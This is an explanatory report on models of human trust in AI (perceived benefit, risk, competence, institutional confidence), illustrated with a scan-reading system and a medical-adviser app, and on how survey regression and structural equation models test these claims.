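# What drives trust in AI systems: perceived benefit, perceived risk and competence

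## What do trust, perceived benefit, perceived risk and competence mean here?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, or to the organisation that runs it, because the person expects it to act well. Psychologists, management scholars and human–computer interaction researchers study it mostly through surveys. They explain the answers by how much good respondents expect AI to do, which harms concern them, how capable they think a system is, and how much confidence they have in the companies and laws behind it.

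*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, while *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), from the same study, reports that 66% use AI intentionally and regularly. At least one person in five therefore uses AI regularly without being willing to trust it. One possible reason is that the researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of four subjects for the questions about attitudes: generative AI, AI in health care, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot every day may have been answering about a system that screens job applicants. Using AI, approving of it and being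 willing to depend on it are also different things, but surveys use the word "trust" for all three.

The four terms are easier to distinguish with an example. A hospital uses an AI system to mark possible tumours on chest scans. A patient has a scan there, and a doctor sees the system's marks and decides what to do next.

### Trust as accepted vulnerability

Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998), in *Not So Different After All*, compared definitions of trust across several disciplines and defined it as a psychological state, "the intention to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" of what another party intends or does. Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, point out that this definition has two components, the acceptance of vulnerability and the positive expectation. Suppose a patient accepts an AI system's reading of a scan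 without asking for a human one, and would be harmed if the system missed a tumour. The patient trusts the system if they accept this risk because they think the reading will probably be right. If they accept it only because there is no other hospital within reach, they are resigned rather than trusting, since they have no positive expectation.

The definition builds on one by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, they describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. On their account, a doctor who re-reads every scan from scratch is not acting on trust, because monitoring avoids the risk. They also insist that "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "trust them to do what?" The doctor may trust the system to find small tumours in the lung but not trust it at all with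 a broken rib.

Perceived trustworthiness is the belief that a system or organisation deserves trust. It is easy to confuse with trust, partly because the two definitions of trust that AI researchers cite most often differ on whether it is an attitude or a willingness. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, take the first view, defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Mayer and colleagues take the second. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, reconcile the two by calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keeping "trust" for the intention that follows once the person has weighed that attitude against the risks. This is awkward for survey research because, on their reading, a question such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures perceived trustworthiness,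 so a patient can answer "a great deal" and still want a human to look at the scan.

Reliance is behaviour, such as the doctor ordering a biopsy because the system marked a spot. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system without trusting it. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (Bach, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reports a finding that people who had to use certain information systems "had no other choice but to trust the systems". In the terms used here, they had no choice but to rely on them. The patient is often in that position, because the hospital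 chose the system and may not mention it.

Acceptance means approving of the use of an AI system, or intending to use it. The patient may approve of AI in cancer screening as a policy and still refuse it for this scan. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) notes that the standard models of technology acceptance centre on usefulness, ease of use and the intention to use. A study built on these models can therefore report a lot about acceptance but little about vulnerability. Authors do not always make clear whether they measured trust or acceptance. Of the 23 empirical studies that Bach and colleagues reviewed, seven defined trust, eight discussed the concept without defining it, and eight did neither.

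### Expected good, expected harm and skill

The beliefs that researchers use to explain trust look different from the two sides of the scanner.

| Belief | Meaning | For the patient | For the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefit | The good outcomes a person expects, personally or for society | An earlier diagnosis | Less time spent on clear scans |
| Perceived risk | The harms a person expects or is concerned about; often called "concerns" | A missed tumour; a leak of medical data | Blame for an error; fading skill |
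| Competence | The belief that the system can do its task well; also called ability or performance | Formed from what the hospital and the news report | Formed from past cases and published accuracy |
| Benevolence | The belief that the system, or whoever runs it, acts in the user's interest | Did the hospital buy it for patients or to save money? | Will the maker fix faults that doctors report? |
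| Integrity | The belief that the system, or whoever runs it, keeps to acceptable principles | Would the hospital admit a mistake? | Did the maker publish the bad results too? |
| Institutional confidence | The belief that laws are adequate and that the organisations behind AI serve the public interest | Does anyone inspect such systems? | Does the law say who is liable? |

Suppose the patient and the doctor both think the system finds tumours earlier, know that it sometimes misses one, and rate it as highly as a good radiologist. They can still decide differently about using it. The patient has one scan and cannot check the reading, so a miss may be irreversible, whereas the doctor sees hundreds of scans and can often correct a miss by looking at the scan again. The doctor might therefore use the system to sort the queue while the patient asks for a human reading. It is just as possible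 that a doctor confident in their own reading ignores the system's marks, while a patient who cannot read a scan is glad to have them.

According to Mayer and colleagues, a person compares their trust with the perceived risk in the situation and goes ahead if trust is higher. They define perceived risk more narrowly than most AI surveys do, including the stakes and circumstances but excluding doubts about the trusted party itself. They would classify a fear that the scan reader will miss a tumour because it reads scans poorly as low perceived ability. Many survey researchers would classify the same fear as a "concern", and a link between low trust and high concern then partly reflects how they sorted the questions.

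Mayer and colleagues treat competence, which they call ability, as specific to a domain. Their example is a person whom coworkers trust with technical analysis but would not send to meet an important customer. A survey that asks whether "AI" is competent without naming a task leaves respondents to choose one themselves.

Benefits and risks also fall on different people. A patient may expect AI to shorten waiting lists for everybody but worry about its effect on their own diagnosis. They may also be pleased with their diagnosis but worry about radiologists' jobs, or about groups of patients for whom the system works less well. The benefits can outweigh the risks for an individual but not for society, so a study that asks about only one of these balances does not measure the other.

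The object of trust can vary too. The patient might trust this scan reader, AI in general, or the hospital that bought the scan reader. Lee and See, reviewing research on trust between people, found no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in a specific party. They also cite evidence that trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depends on whether it seems supportive and just. There is little reason to assume that trust in an AI system and trust in its maker depend on the same things, though settling the question requires evidence about AI. Trust in one party can also be based on trust in another. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Similarly, a patient who knows nothing about the scan reader may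 trust it because they trust the hospital.

### Can software be benevolent or honest?

Competence applies fairly easily to machines as well as people, but benevolence and integrity are harder to apply. Mayer and colleagues define benevolence as how much the trusted party seems to want to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit motive. Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without reward. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, since a firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would have integrity only to someone who approved of that principle. Colquitt and colleagues call ability the "can-do" part of trustworthiness and the other two the "will-do" part, and it is not obvious that an AI system that reads scans has a will-do part.

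Mayer and colleagues confine trust to parties that seem to act of their own will. They write that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. If the scan reader is more like the weather than a colleague, the patient can take a risk on it but trust only the people behind it. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, judge that benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily with non-agentive software". *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* concludes that, in practice, attention shifts to measurable qualities such as reliability and accuracy.

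Lee and See partly disagree. Their definition allows automation to be the trusted agent, and they translate the human qualities into mechanical ones. Integrity becomes "process", or whether the system's algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence becomes "purpose", or whether people are using the system for what its designers intended. This lets the terms apply to machines, but the goodwill is now the designers' rather than the system's.

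Philosophers disagree about what trust requires. *Risk and Trust* (2012) describes a family of views, going back to Hobbes, that treats trust as a kind of risk assessment about another person's behaviour. It also discusses trust as a moral attitude. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) relies on the view that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, and stresses its normative side. If trust is only risk assessment, a patient can easily trust an AI scan reader. If it involves holding someone to an obligation, only the hospital can betray the patient, though a faulty system can still let the patient down.

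Survey researchers don't need to answer this question, because they measure whether people *believe* that a system means well, and people can believe this of a machine that has no intentions. People also use the word "trust" for both people and things. When *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) asked African respondents to describe trust, one wrote of believing that "someone is good and honest" or that "something is safe and reliable". The table's definitions of benevolence and integrity therefore include "whoever runs it". As a result, when a study reports an effect of benevolence, readers have to check whether the question was about the software or the company.

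### Why more trust is not always better

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, which leads people to use the system where they should not. Trust that falls short of those capabilities leads people to reject a useful system. One of their examples of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. As an example of too little trust, they describe operators in some paper mills who undermined the potential benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

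In a hospital, trusting an AI system too much or too little can injure someone. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) warns that miscalibrated trust in a health-care system can lead to misdiagnosis, and Haritz and colleagues add that rejecting a reliable system can also cause harm in medicine. A leaflet that made every patient and doctor trust the scan reader more would help only if they had trusted it too little before.

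Wisniewski and colleagues argue that matching trust to a system's capabilities is not enough, because the right decision also depends on the alternative. Suppose a system finds 90 tumours in 100 and a doctor alone finds 95, with equal numbers of false alarms. A doctor who knows the system's figure but thinks they would find only 80 themselves will wrongly defer to the system whenever the two disagree, even though their view of the system is accurate. Well-founded trust fits both what the system can do and what would happen without it. Opinion surveys usually cannot detect it, because they measure how much people trust AI but not how much the AI in question deserves that trust.

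Trust in AI differs a lot between people. Three in five people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with two in five in advanced economies, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Gillespie thinks the likely reason is that AI offers people in emerging economies more, relative to what they have, and 82% of them report benefits from AI, against 65% in advanced economies. But they are also more likely to report training in AI (50% against 32%) and to rate their own understanding of it highly (64% against 46%), and we can't tell from averages which of these differences matters. Models of trust are meant to explain why one person trusts AI more than another.

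## How do the main models say trust in AI arises?

A model of trust is a set of variables joined by arrows, and each arrow is a claim that changing one variable changes another. Researchers who study AI borrowed most of their models from research on managers and employees, operators of automated plants, office software and online shops. The models share many variables but connect them differently.

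The disagreements are easier to see in an example. Maria has had stomach pain for two weeks, and her doctor can't see her for another ten days. She tries an AI medical adviser, an app sold by a private company. It asks about her symptoms, tells her she probably has acid reflux, and recommends tablets from a pharmacy. She can follow this advice or look for a doctor who can see her sooner.

### Trust weighed against risk

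Mayer and colleagues place three beliefs about the trusted party before trust: its ability, its benevolence and its integrity. They add one characteristic of the person who trusts, the propensity to trust, which is a stable general willingness to trust others. Perceived risk comes in later, when the person decides whether to act:

- trust = *f*(ability, benevolence, integrity, propensity)
- the person acts if trust > perceived risk

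For Maria, acting means taking the tablets and not looking for another doctor. Even if she is willing to do this, she takes no risk until she does.

Mayer and colleagues do not specify the form of the function *f*, but they give some hints. They imagine an employee choosing a mentor. A skilled and honest mentor who has no attachment to the employee might use the employee's confession of a mistake to help the company. A kind but unskilled mentor might damage the employee's career by telling the wrong people. Lacking any one of the three qualities can therefore undermine trust, which suggests that strength in one does not simply make up for weakness in another. But they also think a useful amount of trust can develop when some of the three are weak, and they don't say how weak. The model therefore doesn't determine how much Maria will trust the app if she thinks it is very accurate but also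 thinks the company earns a commission on the tablets.

Propensity sets Maria's trust before she knows anything about the app, and it can strengthen the effect of what she learns later.

The importance of the three beliefs also changes over time. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early on, because people can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence to matter more as the relationship develops. On the first day, Maria can find out whether the company has a record of misleading customers, but she hasn't yet experienced how it treats her when something goes wrong. After she acts, the outcome affects her beliefs. If the tablets work, she will probably think better of the app's ability. If they don't, the model allows for her to doubt its ability or to suspect the commission.

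Mayer and colleagues wrote about people, and they warn that their propositions may not hold outside organisations. The model is easiest to apply to Maria if the trusted party is the company.

### A machine's performance, process and purpose

In Lee and See's model of trust in automation, a person forms beliefs about what the automation does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). These beliefs produce trust, an attitude that leads the person to intend to rely on the automation and then to rely on it. What the person then observes changes their beliefs, and so their trust.

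People can also infer one of these from another. Maria has no record of the app's performance, but its description says its makers designed it to assess common symptoms, so she may infer that it does this well. Lee and See report an experiment in which operators had read a description of what an automated system was for. Their trust began as something like faith in the system's purpose, and only later came to be based on how dependable and predictable it was. Trust in close personal relationships usually develops in the reverse order. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on what information is available rather than developing through a fixed series of stages. They are therefore less committed than Mayer and colleagues to a particular order.

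Trust in this model depends on more than beliefs. Lee and See describe an analytic process, in which people work out what to expect, and an analogical one, in which they judge something by the category it seems to belong to. Maria might trust the app because it looks like the software her clinic uses. Lee and See also think trust is ultimately an emotional response, and that emotion affects careful reasoning more than reasoning affects emotion. If so, a questionnaire that covers only accuracy and privacy will miss part of what produces trust.

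Trust is then one of several influences on a person's intention to rely on the system, along with perceived risk, workload, the effort of using the system and confidence in their own ability. In a study of a vehicle navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. If Maria were a nurse, she might trust the app as much as her neighbour does but use it less, because she would be more confident in her own judgement.

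The loop also means that small differences can grow. One operator trusts a controller slightly more than another does and switches it on. The first sees it work and trusts it more, while the second, working by hand, sees nothing that would raise their trust. Lee and See describe earlier experiments in which a first-order differential equation could account for how trust changed. A simple equation of this type is

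d*T*/d*t* = (*P* − *T*)/*τ*

where *T* is trust, *P* is the level of trust that the system's current performance would eventually produce, and *τ* is a time constant that is larger when trust adjusts more slowly. After a lasting fault *P* drops and *T* falls towards it, quickly at first and then more slowly. The time-series model from those experiments accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance. The operators were running a system continuously, though, and could see the results. Maria may use a medical adviser three times a year and never learn whether it was right about her stomach, so there is less reason to expect her trust to settle at a level that matches its performance.

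### Is trust the attitude or the decision?

Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile Lee and See's view of trust as an attitude with Mayer and colleagues' view of trust as a willingness by reinterpreting a comparison in Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model. Mayer and colleagues write that the person compares "the level of trust" with the perceived risk. Wisniewski and colleagues take "trust" in that sentence to mean perceived trustworthiness, and use "trust" for the decision that results from the comparison.

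This makes the two models compatible, but it moves perceived risk. In the 1995 model, risk comes between trust and action, so Maria can be willing to depend on the app and still not take the tablets because too much is at stake. In the reconciled model, risk comes before trust, so Maria in the same position does not trust the app. The reconciled model therefore mostly can't describe a willingness that never leads to action, as the 1995 model can. But that willingness is hard to observe, and Mayer and colleagues call trust itself the most problematic part of their model to measure.

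Wisniewski and colleagues also put perceived trustworthiness and perceived risk on a common scale, which the 1995 model does not. They represent trustworthiness as a probability distribution over the outcomes a person expects with the AI's help, and risk as a distribution over the outcomes expected without it. They do not suggest that people actually picture these distributions. With the app, Maria expects relief within days, with a small chance that she has an ulcer and it goes untreated. Without it, she expects ten more days of pain, after which the doctor would almost certainly find an ulcer if there is one. She follows the app if she goes by the most likely outcome, but looks for a doctor if she goes by the worst. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, so even a perfect measure of them would not reveal her decision.

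In the 1995 model, higher perceived risk counts against relying on someone. In this scheme, "perceived risk" refers to what would happen without the AI, so higher risk counts in favour of trusting it. One study could therefore report that perceived risk lowers trust and another that it raises trust, when the two might only be defining the term differently.

### Guarantees, familiarity and help menus

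Maria may know nothing about the company but feel safe because regulators inspect medical apps. McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar, who studied trust in web businesses, treated this as a separate variable called institution-based trust, the perception that the context makes the people within it trustworthy. One form is structural assurance, which comes from safeguards such as encryption and legal protection. The other is situational normality, the sense that a situation is ordinary and therefore likely to go well. Both forms affect the intention to trust a business, directly and by improving beliefs about the business.

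In *Trust in Technology*, McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009) applied this structure to the technology itself, in answer to critics who had written that "people trust people, not technology". They gave the example of a brain surgeon. Almost every surgeon tries to operate well, but not all have the skill, so a patient's trust is mainly about skill. A machine can also be capable of a task, so people can trust it in the same sense.

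The argument holds for the surgeon because the patient can assume the surgeon has good intentions. Maria can't assume this of the company if it earns a commission on the tablets it recommends.

In the resulting model, three beliefs about a specific technology lead to a willingness to depend on it. Functionality, the belief that it has the features a task needs, replaces ability. Reliability, the belief that it works consistently, replaces integrity. Helpfulness, the belief that it provides adequate help for its users, for example through a help menu, replaces benevolence. In the questionnaire, the researchers measured helpfulness by asking students who used a database tool called Oracle Developer whether the software offered competent online guidance. Replacing benevolence with helpfulness loses the most meaning, since a medical adviser could have excellent help pages and still steer patients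 towards whatever its owner sells.

Two broader variables, the general propensity to trust technology and institution-based trust, influence these beliefs. The propensity consists of faith that most technologies work and a habit of giving new ones the benefit of the doubt. It affects beliefs about the specific technology both directly and through institution-based trust, which also affects the willingness to depend on that technology. If Maria has used symptom checkers for years and knows that the law makes their owners liable for errors, the model predicts that she will have some trust in this one before she opens it.

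McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Trust in a specific technology*, developed the measures further and argued that trust in the technology itself, alongside trust in people, shapes beliefs and behaviour. *Degrees of Humanness in Technology* (2011) notes that the human measures (ability, benevolence, integrity) and the system measures (functionality, helpfulness, reliability) both seem to work, but that it was unclear when to use which. Either set could plausibly suit an app that replies in sentences and asks how Maria is feeling.

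### Useful and easy to use

The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989, explains why people use a technology and originally had no variable for trust. In the model, the intention to use a system comes from two beliefs: that it will help with a task (perceived usefulness) and that it will be easy to use (perceived ease of use). Ease of use also increases perceived usefulness, because people can get more done with the same effort. Researchers first used the model to explain why people adopt computer systems at work, where the employer usually chooses the software and few employees worry about being cheated by it.

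An online shopper depends on both the website and the seller behind it, whose behaviour nobody can guarantee or monitor. In *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) therefore proposed that the intention to buy depends on the site's usefulness and ease of use and on the shopper's trust in the seller. In their model, that trust depends on structural assurance and situational normality, both also found in McKnight's models, as well as familiarity with the seller and the shopper's calculation of whether the seller would gain by cheating.

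Gefen and colleagues use "trust" in a slightly different sense from Mayer and colleagues. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a review of questionnaires about trust in automation, Razin and Feigh (2023) classify Gefen and colleagues' version as a belief. In this report's terms, it is closer to perceived trustworthiness than to willingness. Razin and Feigh found other researchers treating trust as an attitude, an expectation, a judgement, a willingness, a feeling of confidence or reliance. An arrow from trust to intention can therefore mean different things in two papers. If trust is defined as willingness to use an app, we should expect it to predict the intention to use that app, because the two are nearly the same.

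Maria might intend to use the app simply because it is on her phone and gives an answer ten days earlier than her doctor. Trust is a separate reason to use it. These reasons can also affect each other. If the app is confusing, for example, she may trust it less because she wonders how carefully the company tested it.

Perceived usefulness could plausibly lead to trust or result from it. Maria might trust the app because it has been useful. But medical advice is useful only to someone who believes it, so she might find the app useful because she trusts it. Thatcher, Arsal and McKnight (2004) modeled this second direction in *Trust in Technology*, and their analysis suggested that beliefs about a technology's trustworthiness directly affect both its perceived usefulness and its perceived ease of use. Usefulness is a kind of perceived benefit, so the direction matters for any claim that benefits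 produce trust.

### Four pathways to trust in AI

Gillespie and colleagues designed their model for AI and for whole populations. Four pathways lead to trust, and trust leads to acceptance:

- **Knowledge:** people who understand AI and feel able to use it trust it more.
- **Motivation:** people who expect benefits from AI have a reason to trust it.
- **Uncertainty:** people who are concerned about its risks trust it less.
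- **Institutions:** people who think the laws are adequate, and have confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI, trust it more.

The institutional pathway resembles McKnight's structural assurance, but it covers a whole society's safeguards rather than those around one type of product. The motivational pathway puts perceived benefit before trust, unlike the model of Thatcher and colleagues. The uncertainty pathway also puts perceived risk before trust, whereas Mayer and colleagues weigh risk against trust after trust has formed. Gillespie and colleagues estimated the strength of each pathway from their survey, but they assumed the order of the variables.

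Under this model, Maria may have four reasons to trust the app: she has read about how such systems work, wants an earlier answer, has few worries about her medical data, and thinks that the government regulates health apps properly. The model does not require all four. It also does not describe the moment when she decides whether to take the tablets, because its final variable is acceptance of AI.

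The arrow from trust to acceptance cannot simply mean that acceptance requires trust. In the survey, 54% of people were wary about trusting AI and 72% accepted its use, so at least 26% were wary but still accepted it. Acceptance may need less trust than reliance does, since approving of something commits a person to little. People may also accept AI for reasons other than trust, such as a feeling that it will arrive whatever anyone thinks.

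### Where risk, benefit and competence belong

| Model | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Weighed against trust before a person acts | Part of the stakes in the situation | A cause of trust |
| Lee and See | Joins trust in forming the intention to rely | Part of the definition: the agent helps a person reach a goal | A cause of trust |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | The outcomes expected without the AI | The gains expected with the AI, compared with those without it | Influences perceived trustworthiness |
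| McKnight and colleagues | A condition that makes trust necessary | No separate variable | A cause of the willingness to depend |
| Technology acceptance with trust | Something that trust reduces | A cause of the intention to use; in some versions, an effect of trust | Largely contained in usefulness |
| Gillespie and colleagues | A cause of trust | A cause of trust | No pathway of its own |

The models differ most on the role of perceived risk. McKnight and colleagues treat it as a condition of trust, because they hold that every situation involving trust includes risk, uncertainty and a lack of full control. Mayer and colleagues agree that the need for trust arises only in a risky situation, but they also treat risk as a threshold that trust has to exceed. Several online shopping studies reviewed in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping* treat perceived risk as a consequence of trust, with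 trust reducing the uncertainty that shoppers feel. *The impact of initial consumer trust on intentions to transact* says trust allows consumers to "overcome" perceptions of risk, which could mean either that trust reduces the perceived risk or that trust outweighs it.

These positions are partly compatible because they concern different risks. An untreated ulcer is dangerous whatever Maria thinks of the app, and that danger makes trust necessary. The chance that the app has missed an ulcer depends on its ability, and her estimate of that chance should fall as her trust rises. Maria may already have worried that AI companies misuse medical data before she heard of this one, and that worry could well be a cause of distrust. A questionnaire that groups all three under "perceived risk" cannot show which model is right, because the answers can be read as support for any of them.

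Experiments could separate these three accounts of perceived risk better than a single survey can. If risk is a cause of trust, reducing people's concerns should increase their trust. If risk weighs against trust when people decide whether to act, lower stakes should lead more people to act while their trust stays the same. If risk is a consequence of trust, persuading people that the company is honest should reduce the risk they see, even when they learn nothing new about the danger. In a survey that questions everyone once, all three accounts can produce the same pattern, in which people who see more risk are less willing to use the app. Researchers face the same difficulty when they argue about whether trust comes before perceived benefits and risks or whether all of them express one general attitude.

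Every model except McKnight's includes benefit, though often as part of another concept. Razin and Feigh make it part of their definition of trust, which requires a person to believe that they could not reach a goal with a better net outcome on their own. Under that definition, if Maria were a nurse who expected to judge her symptoms better than the app does, she could not trust it, however capable and honest it seemed. Under Mayer and colleagues' model, she could trust the app but have no reason to use it. If benefit is part of what trust means, a finding that people who expect benefits also trust AI is partly true by definition.

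Competence is the most settled driver, since three of the models make it a cause of trust or of the willingness to depend. But a system's competence is easy to confuse with its benefit and with the user's own competence. An app can be very good at diagnosing stomach complaints and bring no benefit to someone who already has a diagnosis. Gillespie and colleagues' knowledge pathway includes people's confidence that they can use AI effectively, which is about the user's competence. Lee and See expect a user's self-confidence to have the opposite effect and favour doing the task by hand, but they mean confidence in doing the task without the machine.

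### Four changes to Maria's situation

If Maria's pain gets sharply worse, Mayer and colleagues' model predicts that her trust in the company stays the same but the risk she perceives rises, so she may stop following the advice. Lee and See's model gives much the same result. The four-pathway model has no variable for how ill she is, so it predicts no change in her trust unless the pain makes her more concerned about AI itself, which would lower it. In Wisniewski and colleagues' account, the effect depends on how the pain changes her alternatives. If no doctor can see her that night, she may become more willing to trust the app.

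Suppose instead that the government starts licensing medical apps and this one gets a licence. McKnight's models and the four-pathway model predict more trust. The original technology acceptance model predicts no change, because the app is as useful and easy to use as before. But Mayer and colleagues argue that strong controls can stop trust from developing, because people may attribute good behaviour to the controls. Maria might be more willing to use the app without thinking any better of the company, because the company now has to behave well. Whether regulation has increased her trust then depends on whether we mean trust in the app, the company or the regulator.

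A published trial might show that the app diagnoses stomach complaints as well as a family doctor does. Almost every model predicts that this will help, but the models differ on how. In the technology acceptance model, the trial makes the app seem more useful, which can increase Maria's intention to use it without affecting her trust. For McKnight and colleagues, it improves her view of the app's functionality and so makes her more willing to depend on it. For Mayer and colleagues, it improves her view of the app's ability, but the commission on the tablets can still keep her trust low. In the four-pathway model, the trial can help only through another factor, such as greater expected benefits or fewer concerns. If patients who know about the commission respond to the trial as strongly as patients who don't, that would count against Mayer and colleagues' model.

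Finally, suppose Maria's own doctor has a cancellation and can see her tomorrow. The app now saves her one day instead of ten, so it is less useful, and the technology acceptance model predicts that she is less likely to use it. If she counts the days saved as a benefit of AI, the four-pathway model predicts that she also trusts it less. In Mayer and colleagues' model, her alternatives affect whether she acts on her trust, not how much she trusts the app. She can trust it as much as she did yesterday and still go to the doctor, so a researcher who recorded only whether she followed its advice would wrongly conclude that her trust had fallen.

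## How do regression and structural equation models test such claims?

Researchers test a model of trust mostly by asking people how strongly they agree with statements, then estimating how well some answers predict others. Both regression and structural equation modelling (SEM) give a number for each link in the model. Regression predicts one outcome from several beliefs at once. SEM estimates a network of regressions together, along with how well the statements measure each belief.

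In *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, Gu and Zhang (2026) surveyed 697 people in China about medical AI, mostly through links that respondents passed on over the messaging app WeChat. In their model, perceived risk affects trust, trust affects attitude, and both trust and attitude affect acceptance, measured as the intention to use medical AI. They define trust as the belief that medical AI is reliable, honest and focused on patients' well-being. This is perceived trustworthiness, so we can learn little from their coefficients about whether people would be willing to depend on an AI's diagnosis.

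### From statements to a scale

A single survey statement is a poor measure of a belief. Whether a respondent agrees that medical AI is reliable may depend on their mood that day, or they may take "reliable" to mean that the computer won't crash. Researchers therefore use several statements, called items, for each belief and average the answers, so that the effects of mood and wording partly cancel out.

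Reliability is the share of the differences in people's scores that comes from something the items have in common rather than from such accidents. The usual estimate is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* standardised items with an average correlation of *r*, it is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Four items with an average correlation of .50 have an alpha of .80, and eight items with the same average correlation have an alpha of .89. A high alpha can therefore mean only that the questionnaire is long, or that it repeats nearly the same question several times. It also doesn't show that the items measure a single belief. Worries about privacy and worries about radiologists' jobs would form a scale with a high alpha if the same people tended to have both. Gu and Zhang's alphas run from .88 to .95.

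Factor analysis treats the belief as a latent variable, which nobody observes but which affects every answer:

*x* = *λξ* + *ε*

Here *x* is the answer to one item, *ξ* is the latent variable, *λ* is the item's loading and *ε* is everything else that influenced the answer. If the variables are standardised, a loading of .85 means the belief accounts for 72% of the variance in that item (.85²).

In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide beforehand which items belong to which latent variable, then check whether that grouping could have produced the correlations in the data. Suppose all of Gu and Zhang's trust and acceptance items had loadings of .85. Two trust items should correlate at about .72 (.85 × .85). The latent variables for trust and acceptance correlate at about .62 in their data, so a trust item and an acceptance item should correlate at about .45 (.85 × .62 × .85). If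 the real correlations were far from these values, some items would be in the wrong group, or the groups would not be separate. Passing this check doesn't prove that scales with different names measure different things, or show how much of a correlation comes from asking everything in one questionnaire.

### Two beliefs in one regression

Once each belief has a score, the simplest test of a claim about benefits and risks is the equation

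Trust = *b*₁ · Benefit + *b*₂ · Risk + error

Regression finds the two weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. If all three scores are standardised, the weights depend only on three correlations: trust with benefit, *r*(T,B); trust with risk, *r*(T,R); and benefit with risk, *r*(B,R).

*b*₁ = (*r*(T,B) − *r*(T,R) × *r*(B,R)) / (1 − *r*(B,R)²)

*b*₂ = (*r*(T,R) − *r*(T,B) × *r*(B,R)) / (1 − *r*(B,R)²)

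The variance explained is R² = *b*₁ × *r*(T,B) + *b*₂ × *r*(T,R).

Take an invented survey in which trust correlates at .50 with perceived benefit and at −.30 with perceived risk, while benefit and risk correlate at −.40. Then:

- *b*₁ = (.50 − .12) / .84 = .45
- *b*₂ = (−.30 + .20) / .84 = −.12
- R² = .45 × .50 + (−.12) × (−.30) = .26

The weight for benefit is close to its correlation with trust, but the weight for risk is less than half of risk's correlation with trust. This is because people who see a lot of risk also tend to expect little benefit, and low expected benefit goes with low trust. If two people differ by one standard deviation in perceived risk and we know nothing else about them, we should expect their trust to differ by .30 standard deviations. If we also know that they expect the same benefits, we should expect a difference of only .12. Teaching notes from the Personality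 Project split the correlation into two parts. The −.30 consists of a direct part, −.12, and a part that runs through the overlap with benefit, −.40 × .45 = −.18.

A predictor's weight therefore depends on which other predictors are in the equation and on how strongly the predictors correlate with each other. In the table below, the correlations with trust stay at .50 and −.30, and only the correlation between benefit and risk changes.

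| Correlation of benefit with risk | Weight of benefit | Weight of risk | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| .00 | .50 | −.30 | .34 |
| −.40 | .45 | −.12 | .26 |
| −.60 | .50 | .00 | .25 |
| −.70 | .57 | +.10 | .25 |

In the last row, people who see more risk still trust less on average, but the weight for perceived risk is positive. A reader who saw only the weights might conclude that seeing more risk makes people trust AI more.

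The same thing happens in real surveys. Gu and Zhang used six ethical concerns about medical AI to predict overall perceived risk. Concern about safety and reliability correlates with perceived risk at .67, but its weight is only .085, the smallest of the six. The six concerns intercorrelate at .60 to .71, so someone who worries about privacy, fairness and accountability usually worries about safety too. The safer conclusion is that concern about safety adds little to a prediction that already includes the other five concerns. Gu and Zhang go further and infer from the weights that people's judgements of risk centre more on humane care, fairness and transparency.

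Splitting a belief into parts can also make it look less important. In *A two-step structural equation modeling and explainable machine learning framework*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 880 Chinese students' intention to use generative AI. They divided perceived risk into personal, academic and social risk but treated perceived usefulness as a single belief. If the three risks overlap, none of their weights represents perceived risk in general, and comparing usefulness with any one of them would understate the importance of risk.

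### Unreliable scales

Holding benefit fixed works only if the survey measures benefit well. In the row of the table where benefit and risk correlate at −.60, risk has no weight of its own. If the benefit scale has a reliability of .70, random error multiplies every correlation with benefit by the square root of .70, about .84. The correlation between benefit and trust then drops from .50 to .42, the one between benefit and risk shrinks from −.60 to −.50, and the formula gives risk a weight of −.12. The researcher would report that risk lowers trust even among people who expect the same benefits, but the comparison was between people with the same benefit *scores*, whose expectations still differed.

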